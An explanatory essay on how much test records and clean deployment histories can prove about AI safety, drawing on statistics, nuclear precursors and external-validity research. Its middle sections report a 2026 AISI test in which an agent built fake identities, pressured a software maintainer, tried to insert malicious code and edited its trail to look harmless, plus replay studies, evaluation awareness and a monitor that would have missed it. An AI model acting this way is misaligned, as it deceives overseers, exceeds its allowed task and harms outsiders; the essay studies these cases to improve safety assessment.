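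The account can't show which change helped. The Nairobi researchers could compare clinicians with and without the tool, but nobody ran a second shop with the old model and the new software. Anthropic acknowledges that the phases weren't cleanly separated, because the team kept changing the setup. Its profit figures also combine all the locations, so they don't show whether the original shop recovered or the new ones earned the money.

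The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's employees know how language models go wrong and some of them enjoyed exploiting those weaknesses. Ordinary shoppers might be easier to deal with, but professional fraudsters would try harder than employees looking for a bargain. It is therefore unclear whether the office was a hard or easy test.

Profit is also a poor measure of safety. A better one is how often people succeed when they try to talk the shopkeeper into something improper, which requires a count of the attempts. A shop could become profitable while that rate stayed the same, as long as it earned enough from its other customers.

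### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge in a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

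In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

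Nine of the 10 runs came from Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, and the other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in 35. The remaining five models did nothing similar in a combined 44 runs. The rate for Mythos 5 was 21 per cent, but its runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the nine runs might have gone differently without the earlier ones.

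The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking in released models. A mistake in some of the task prompts led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour, but notes that in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

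AISI concluded that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that nobody could yet say how likely it was elsewhere. Axios reported that Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic then investigated the incident itself in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes the behaviour as overreach and dishonesty, and reports that the company judged it severe.

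### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas" in the exercise, so it might have mistaken a real person for a simulated one. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident at AISI for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed its misleading language, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue from the edited summary, with another program simulating the internet.

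Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, with about four additions it answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. A mistake about who was real therefore cannot fully explain why it continued.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were also poor. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

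The researchers also replayed the incident on other models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack while stating, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never continued. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

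The results of replaying one incident might depend on its peculiarities, so the researchers also used 100 invented scenarios. In each one, an agent starts with a hacking challenge that has a permitted target and a summary of its earlier failed attempts. The test measures how far the agent goes towards attacking somebody else. A language model simulates the outside world, so nobody real is at risk.

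| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
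| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates show that the July incident was not a freak event. They also make it possible to compare models, which a single incident cannot. But they do not estimate how often agents attack strangers overall, because every scenario starts with an agent that is stuck.

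The last column matters as much as the percentages. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of an obstacle that a more capable model with the same tendencies might have got past. OpenAI's later models did score worse, with 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

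The trend therefore depends on the developer. Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5 while OpenAI's got worse, so averaging the two would hide both trends. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) drew attention to the increase at OpenAI before most of these figures were public.

### Falling rates and evaluation awareness

Anthropic's own tests also show a large improvement. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer, and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

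Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better than Mythos 5 because it recognised the test, so the roughly twelvefold difference between them may not be a reliable measure of how much safer it is in this respect. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called *evaluation awareness*, may change how it behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in 96 per cent of cases. In the 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues used, Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

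A simple formula shows why this weakens the comparison:

test rate = (share suspicious × failure rate when suspicious) + (share unsuspecting × failure rate when unsuspecting).

Suppose Mythos 5.2 was also suspicious in 96 per cent of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, its failure rate when unsuspecting was the same 3.1 per cent. But if it behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, all its failures came from the other 4 per cent of scenarios, where its failure rate was 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78 per cent. The test result alone is consistent with both rates and anything in between, so Mythos 5.2 could be much safer than Mythos 5 in real use, or more dangerous.

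The same calculation for Mythos 5, which was suspicious in 2 per cent of cases, gives a failure rate of between 38 and 40 per cent when it did not suspect a test. The older model's bad score would so be far more informative than the newer model's good one. However, the calculation assumes that the model writes down its suspicions. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 per cent of cases. It may have recognised more tests than it mentioned, or the question may have suggested the answer.

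The 78 per cent figure is an extreme case, and we have no particular reason to believe it. A model that considers that it might be in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, and the 96 per cent and the sandbox figures come from different tests. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that awareness of being tested for alignment generally leads models not to attack, and they think this awareness may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well.

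AISI's researchers say only that they cannot tell whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. Both explanations could be true. Newer models usually wrote that they had stopped because the attack was out of bounds or harmful. A better-trained model would behave this way, but so would a model that expected someone to grade its reasoning.

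Another kind of suspicion can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it received from the simulated world were fabricated. An agent that thinks its victims are imaginary may attack more readily than it would attack real people, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 32 per cent could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the attacks still broke the rules of the task. They also recommend taking such failures seriously because models can be wrong about what is simulated, as in the case of the July maintainer. OpenAI has found signs that a model held the same belief in 0.76 per cent of its staff's real work with it.

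### What one failure can refute

Before July, AISI had seen no clear need to tell agents not to deceive strangers on the internet, because the models had already had alignment training. A single run showed that this assumption was wrong. Hundreds of earlier runs without trouble could not offset that evidence, because agents that rarely do such things could also have produced them.

A single success, by contrast, cannot establish that an agent is safe. AISI tested three earlier Anthropic models in simulated scenarios and described the clean result only as encouraging initial evidence. OpenAI likewise warns in the GPT-6 Astra System Card (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

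A company can search its own records for failures and still miss some, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July search, which found three break-ins, missed a set of runs with internet access that included a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it still depends on Claude recognising a break-in, and the records come largely from tests and training rather than from customers.

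A single success is enough to prove a claim about ability. One profitable shop shows that an agent can run a shop at a profit, but Claudius's losses in the first month did not show that no agent could. A company that offers one successful deployment as proof of safety is confusing what its agent can do with what it never does.

Even a refutation depends on getting the facts right. If a person had secretly been controlling Mythos 5, the July incident would not have been evidence about the model. AISI's replays strengthened the refutation by ruling out a more plausible excuse, that the incident came from a simple mistake about who was real.

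### When a test failure matters in ordinary use

Willison considers the July behaviour unsurprising given how AISI set up the test. But even a predictable failure matters wherever the same conditions occur, so it is useful to compare each test condition with the work people give agents.

Some of the conditions are common. Programmers often give agents internet access, and any agent can get stuck on a task that it has no permitted way to finish. Other conditions are rare. Few people ask an agent to break into anything, and the public cannot switch off the hacking filters, which would probably have blocked much of what GPT-6 Astra did in simulation, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues studied only hacking challenges and do not claim that their results extend to other work. Anthropic argues that behaviour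 like that in its own four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use.

Researchers can also restore a missing condition and run the test again. In July, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs instead of all of them. The missing instruction therefore explains much, but not all, of the behaviour, and an instruction from the user might have worked better than one in a summary. A rerun with the filters on would be the most informative for ordinary users.

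The July incident is weak evidence of danger for a clinic whose agent books appointments, but close to direct evidence for an AI developer whose staff use unfiltered agents on security work. Such a developer may rely on monitoring, but monitoring can fail for the same reason as the model's judgement. Anthropic found that, in one of its own incidents, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified.

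An agent has also put pressure on a maintainer outside any test. Anthropic reports that an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. As in the July incident, the agent responded to a refusal by acting against the person responsible. Filters against hacking would probably not have stopped it, since publishing a hostile article requires no hacking.

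## How much a record without accidents can prove

Many organisations that deploy AI have used it for some period without any accident that they know of, and they may offer this record as proof of safety. Statisticians can calculate how much such a record proves if a few assumptions hold.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each use of a system has the same probability *p* of causing harm, and that the uses are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single use is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have given the record less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The highest value they cannot reject is the one for which

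(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to the Canadian statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another, which implies that the second series had only about 25 patients.

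In Boston, doctors did not have to stop any of 100 chats with the medical chatbot AMIE, so the rate of chats that need stopping could be as high as 3 per cent. A chatbot with 10,000 harmless consultations could still harm 3 patients in 10,000, or 300,000 in a billion uses. The true number could also be zero, because 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of uses on record, is the highest rate that fits the record, not an estimate of the actual rate.

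The rule assumes that someone notices every harm. If staff notice only one harm in ten, the bound is ten times higher, and after 10,000 consultations with no recorded harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of these bounds can also give a result that is too pessimistic. If ten hospitals each have 1,000 clean uses, each hospital's bound is 3 in 1,000, and so is the average of the ten bounds. But if the hospitals share the same underlying rate, pooling their 10,000 clean uses gives a bound of 3 in 10,000.

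### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, turned the question round in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They asked how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

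A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026, but only after years of carrying the public.

If someone dies during the test, the cars have to drive farther. Kalra and Paddock's formula for any number of failures gives the following distances.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
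|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

The first death therefore adds 160 million miles to the distance required. A good car could easily need those extra miles. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and even one with a tenth of the human rate would have about a one in four chance of a death over that distance.

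More precise claims require much more driving. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a death rate 20 per cent below the human one would take 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human rate. This is why the evidence on robotaxis is much better for injuries than for deaths.

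Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommend simulation, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### Extremely low failure rates

Some systems have to be far safer than cars. Aviation authorities commonly require that critical equipment on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, confirming that rate through testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running non-stop.

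They also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the probability that a system with *t*₀ clean hours will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. For the chatbot with 10,000 clean consultations, the formula gives a 91 per cent chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, a 50 per cent chance for the next 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance for the next million. Littlewood and Strigini admit that assuming such complete ignorance is rather unrealistic, since an engineer usually knows something about how a system was built.

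However, prior knowledge helps only if it is already strong. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must start out believing that the chance is 46 per cent, because the test adds only 4 percentage points.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not.

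Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program judging the results could be trusted. AI developers now face the same doubt. They can send a chatbot millions of test prompts, but if the judge misses one harmful answer in 20, a perfect score does not rule out harmful answers. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that readers thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, when they had argued only that each kind of evidence has limits, which differ between systems.

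### Combining a clean record with other evidence

Later researchers have looked for a careful way to include what engineers know before testing starts. Bayesian statistics does this by starting from a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it as results arrive. But few people can justify a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only a limited statement from an assessor, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that these cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers." The method then uses the prior that leads to the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit the statement.

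If nobody has died, the least favourable prior gives a 90 per cent chance that the cars are exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10 per cent chance that they are just about as deadly. Those are odds of 9 to 1 in the cars' favour, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the safer cars would have a 99 per cent chance of a record without deaths, and cars as deadly as human drivers would have a 47 per cent chance. Such a record is therefore 2.1 times as likely if the cars are safer, which raises the odds to the required 19 to 1. That distance is a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock calculated. But if the assessor's initial confidence is 10 per cent rather than 90, the same method requires 476 million miles.

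Most of the confidence thus comes from the assessor's starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying that belief with a simple, separate safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional methods. A chatbot giving medical advice has no obvious equivalent, because checking its advice is about as hard as giving it.

With 90 per cent initial confidence, a single death would also raise the required distance under the formula from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. After a death, the least favourable prior is one in which the cars, if safe, are almost perfect. Such cars would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death makes it look much more likely that the cars are unsafe. An assessor who believed that the cars were good but not perfect would reasonably react less strongly.

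*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to deliberate pessimism more generally, arguing that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A cautious bound can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a hospital's old software harms 2 patients in 1,000, and a new program has been used 1,000 times without harming anyone. If the hospital compares the old rate with the new program's upper bound of 3 in 1,000, it will keep the old software, although the new program is probably safer.

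Developers can also base the size of a release on the system's safety record so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian bounds to plan a staged deployment. The first stage is small, so few people are at risk while confidence is low, and each stage without accidents supports a somewhat larger one. This limits the harm if developers are wrong about the system's safety, but it is too slow for a company that wants to reach a hundred million users in a week.

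### Looking for rare answers directly

Researchers can give a language model the same request thousands of times, a kind of test that cars do not allow. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and give a dangerous answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, but 74 per cent of them produced at least one harmful answer when it answered each one 10,000 times. For the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

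Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method could estimate rates of about this size from 500 answers. With 500 answers from the original model, none of them harmful, the rule of three could only have shown that the rate was below 6 in 1,000.

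In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted how likely the riskiest request in a large deployment would be to produce a bad answer. They measured this probability for each request in a small set, saw how fast it rose towards the riskiest requests, and extended the trend. In 86 per cent of the tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that trouble is likely, but not to estimate the risk precisely.

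Both methods extract more information from a test than counting failures does. But they still need a reliable judge of what is harmful, and their estimates may not hold for requests unlike those in the test. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three applies only to a system that does not change. *Certified Control* (2021) notes that any change to a driverless car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from its earlier miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test evidence come from the same version of the software. The Boston researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model after 50 patients, so strictly they had two clean records of 50 patients, each compatible with a rate as high as about 6 per cent.

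Discarding the old version's record seems wasteful if the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the record an assessor could keep if the old version had driven 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further testing. One who is 99 per cent sure needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs about 170 million. That is more than the 69 million the old version needed, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but has only a comparison with it as evidence for the new one.

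A record without accidents also proves less when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. In its example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 accident-free winter situations count as much as about 120 accident-free summer ones. Collecting more winter data soon stops helping because it cannot show whether the seasons are comparable.

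Uses may also not be independent. If 10,000 consultations cover only 500 different medical problems, and the chatbot always handles the same problem in the same way, the record is worth only 500 tests, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 60 in 10,000. Failures often cluster because a system receives a run of similar inputs, as when a driverless car travels many difficult miles through a storm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, once an assessor doubts independence, a record without failures can justify less confidence than one with a few. A few scattered failures suggest that the system has faced varied conditions, while a record without any may come from the same easy conditions repeated.

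The type of failure matters as well as the number. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether to override a car's driving system. The software can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. They found that records that list failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Finally, people adapt. Jones and colleagues assume that adversaries don't change their methods in response to the model, but real attackers do. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request or repeat it. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The attacker can then publish a wording that works, and thousands of people can use it the same day. A year without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence about the following year,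 especially if the system has become a more valuable target. Ordinary users adapt too. A doctor who has seen a tool give good advice for a year may stop checking its advice.

### The sites nobody hears about

All these calculations assume that the reader sees the whole record. Suppose ten hospitals each use a company's product 1,000 times. Five of them have one incident each, and the company publishes case studies of the other five. The table also shows the same situation with 100 hospitals.

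| | Uses | Incidents | Rate per 10,000 uses | 95% upper bound per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 hospitals | 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 10.5 |
| The 5 published | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All 100 hospitals | 100,000 | 50 | 5 | 6.3 |
| The 50 published | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

If a cautious reader applies the rule of three to the published cases, the bound is just above the actual rate with ten hospitals but about eight times too low with 100. Each additional accident-free hospital makes the reader more confident in a false conclusion, whereas more data would normally correct a mistake. The published record would show no accidents whatever the true rate, as long as some hospitals had been lucky.

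If a company reports no incidents at five sites, readers need to know how many sites it has in total. If it has ten, they could ask about the other five or assume that each had at least one incident. A company can also choose which period to report. If a system causes harm once in 1,000 uses on average, about 1 in 20 harms will be followed by more than 3,000 uses without another. The company could start its record the day after its last accident and present that stretch as its full record. To prevent this kind of selection, someone has to fix the sites and dates before the results are known.

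### Catastrophes that have not happened

For the worst harms, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, even a complete record may contain no events, which would leave no cases to study. Ten years without such an attack are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26 per cent. They also barely distinguish between smaller risks, since the chance of ten years without an attack is 90 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 and 99 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000.

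Nuclear engineers face the same problem with meltdowns and deal with it partly by studying *precursors*, events that could have led to a disaster if something else had also gone wrong. They also use event trees, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as starting from an event such as a loss of coolant and branching on whether each safety system and operator action succeeds. Each step happens often enough to count, even if the whole sequence has never occurred.

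In an invented example, a fleet of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, so the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. But the fleet has lost coolant 10 times, the backup pumps have failed in 1 test out of 100, and operators have made the wrong decision in 1 simulator exercise out of 10. If these failures are independent, the chance of a meltdown is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

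The tree also shows how serious a near miss was. If a reactor lost coolant and its pump failed, leaving only the operators to prevent a meltdown, the chance of disaster that day was 1 in 10. A regulator would investigate urgently, even though nobody was hurt.

Precursors help only if people report and act on them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar sequence melted part of a reactor core 18 months later.

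Nuclear operators now have to report events much less dramatic than accidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a Connecticut utility that notified the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment had been non-functional for eight hours. The paper proposes similar reporting for AI, covering events that weaken a developer's argument that its system is safe. For instance, if a novice used a chatbot to design and spread malware, the developer would have to report it even if its safety argument had never mentioned malware.

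The July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project fits this description well. The maintainer's refusal was one of the last barriers. To estimate how close the incident came to serious harm, we would need to know how often maintainers accept such code and how far it usually spreads afterwards. Researchers could measure the acceptance rate with harmless test submissions, if maintainers agreed to take part.

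For larger AI catastrophes, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that experts disagree about both which scenarios belong in the tree and how probable they are. Reactor engineers know which pipes can break and what happens next, but nobody has a comparable list for a highly capable AI agent. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) argues that working through scenarios can give decision-makers a sense of the range of outcomes even without numbers or a complete list. This is useful for deciding where to add safeguards, but it cannot show that the risk is below 1 in a million.

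Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make an accident look less likely than it is, because barriers tend to fail together. In the reactor example, suppose that 1 loss of coolant in 10 comes from a flood that also disables the pumps, and that the operators then fail half the time. That route alone has a probability of 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, 50 times the original estimate. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software. Programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Failures of AI safeguards may be even more closely linked, since the reasoning that misled Mythos 5 would probably have misled Anthropic's monitor too.

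A falling number of precursors is ambiguous too. Companies testing driverless cars have long counted how often a human driver had to take over, but Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend. Drivers who trust the car more may take over less often, even if the car is no safer. An AI agent that learned to hide its failed attempts would also leave fewer precursors to count.

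## From one site to a general claim

A hospital considering an AI tool usually has evidence from other hospitals and none of its own. In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) argues that a good result elsewhere supports a prediction about a new site only if two more conditions hold. The intervention must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and at least some people at the new site must have a complete set of *support factors*, the local conditions on which the intervention depends. For example, a warning about a dangerous dose can prevent harm only if it appears before the clinician has finished prescribing and the clinic stocks a safer drug.

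Cartwright's *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'* gives the example of smaller school classes, which improved children's reading scores in randomised trials in Tennessee. California then cut its class sizes almost in half across the whole state in about a year, and saw little improvement. The rapid change doubled the demand for teachers and classrooms, and the quality of both fell. According to a World Bank review of a book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, Tennessee had tried smaller classes only in schools with spare rooms and enough qualified teachers.

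The usual explanation is that smaller classes still helped Californian children, but worse teaching cancelled the benefit. Cartwright compares this to a magnet that lifts a pin while gravity still pulls it down. Suppose a safeguard does less than expected at a second hospital. The outcome figures could look the same whether a hurried rollout cancelled the benefit or the safeguard cannot work there at all. The hospital should fix the rollout in the first case and drop the safeguard in the second.

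Cartwright and Hardie reject the common view that a result will hold wherever the new site is similar enough to the old one, because no two sites are alike in everything and most differences don't matter. Knowing which differences do matter requires understanding how the measure works. Cartwright concedes that researchers have well-studied methods for showing that something worked somewhere, but no comparable method for showing that it has a stable tendency to work. This is the argument's practical weakness, since a hospital can never be certain that its list of support factors is complete.

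### A charity, a ministry and a business register

In 2011 Kenya's government reported a shortage of 61,000 teachers. One remedy was to hire extra teachers on short contracts, which schools could renew for those who did well. Charities had already run such schemes successfully. *Scaling Up What Works*, by Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, tested whether the government could do the same.

J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* describes a trial in which researchers randomly divided 192 schools into three equal groups. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, each school in the second got one through the government, and schools in the third got none. Test scores rose in the first group and, on average, did not change in the second.

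The scheme, the country and the years were the same, so the difference must come from who ran it. Teachers hired through the charity were in class 73 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent, and had shorter pay delays. The teachers' union was also demanding permanent jobs for all contract teachers, and contract teachers in the government's schools were less likely to believe that their contracts depended on performance. One of the scheme's support factors was probably teachers' belief that their effort would affect whether their contracts were renewed.

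The government might have been able to supply what was missing. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations, a large gain, in schools where it combined higher pay, central hiring and training for school committees. But this was the best result among eight combinations, and only four schools tried that combination.

A "one-stop shop" lets a business owner complete several registrations in one place. Studies in Mexico and Colombia had found that registrations rose by about 5 per cent. The Brazilian state of Minas Gerais then extended its own version to smaller and more remote towns. But when Bruhn and McKenzie (2013) analysed 56 months of records from 822 municipalities in *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Municipal Reforms*, they found that registrations fell. They fell by about 10 per cent in the first two months, according to the World Bank's *One-stop shops*, and the towns did not catch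 up later.

Nobody has established why. Bruhn and McKenzie suggest that officials were slow to learn the new system, or that linking the registrations stopped firms from getting one permit without the others, as many had done before. The social scientist Michael Woolcock instead blames villagers' distrust of the government. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so a neighbouring state could not tell from the average effect alone how to avoid the same result.

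### Woolcock's three questions

Woolcock, who cites both studies, proposes three questions to ask before assuming a result will hold elsewhere. The first is about *causal density*, the extent to which an outcome depends on many people and steps that interact in unpredictable ways. It is low for a wristwatch and high for raising a child. To judge a project, Woolcock asks how many exchanges between people it involves, how much discretion staff have, how much pressure they are under to do something else, and whether they can follow a known procedure or have to invent one. For the most complex projects, he would assume a result does not generalise until somebody shows that it does.

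This is easy to overlook with AI because software can be copied exactly. A program that measures a tumour on a scan has a fairly low causal density, but an assistant that clinicians can overrule, like the one in Nairobi, has a much higher one, even if every clinic runs the same code.

*Implementation capability* is whether the organisation at the new site can carry out the plan. Organisations can fail at even simple tasks. Researchers posted letters to ten non-existent addresses in each of 159 countries, all of which had agreed to return such letters. In 25 countries, none of the ten letters came back within 90 days. A hospital that promises to have a nurse review every AI alert should therefore show that its nurses have the time.

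*Reasoned expectations* concern how soon an effect should appear and whether it should last. Evaluators usually measure twice and draw a straight line between the two points, but many effects start slowly or fade. The Nairobi tool did little in its first month, so a clinic that stopped after four weeks would have judged it ineffective. A safeguard can also look best at the start, while staff are still checking its output carefully. Two sites may therefore get different results only because they are at different stages.

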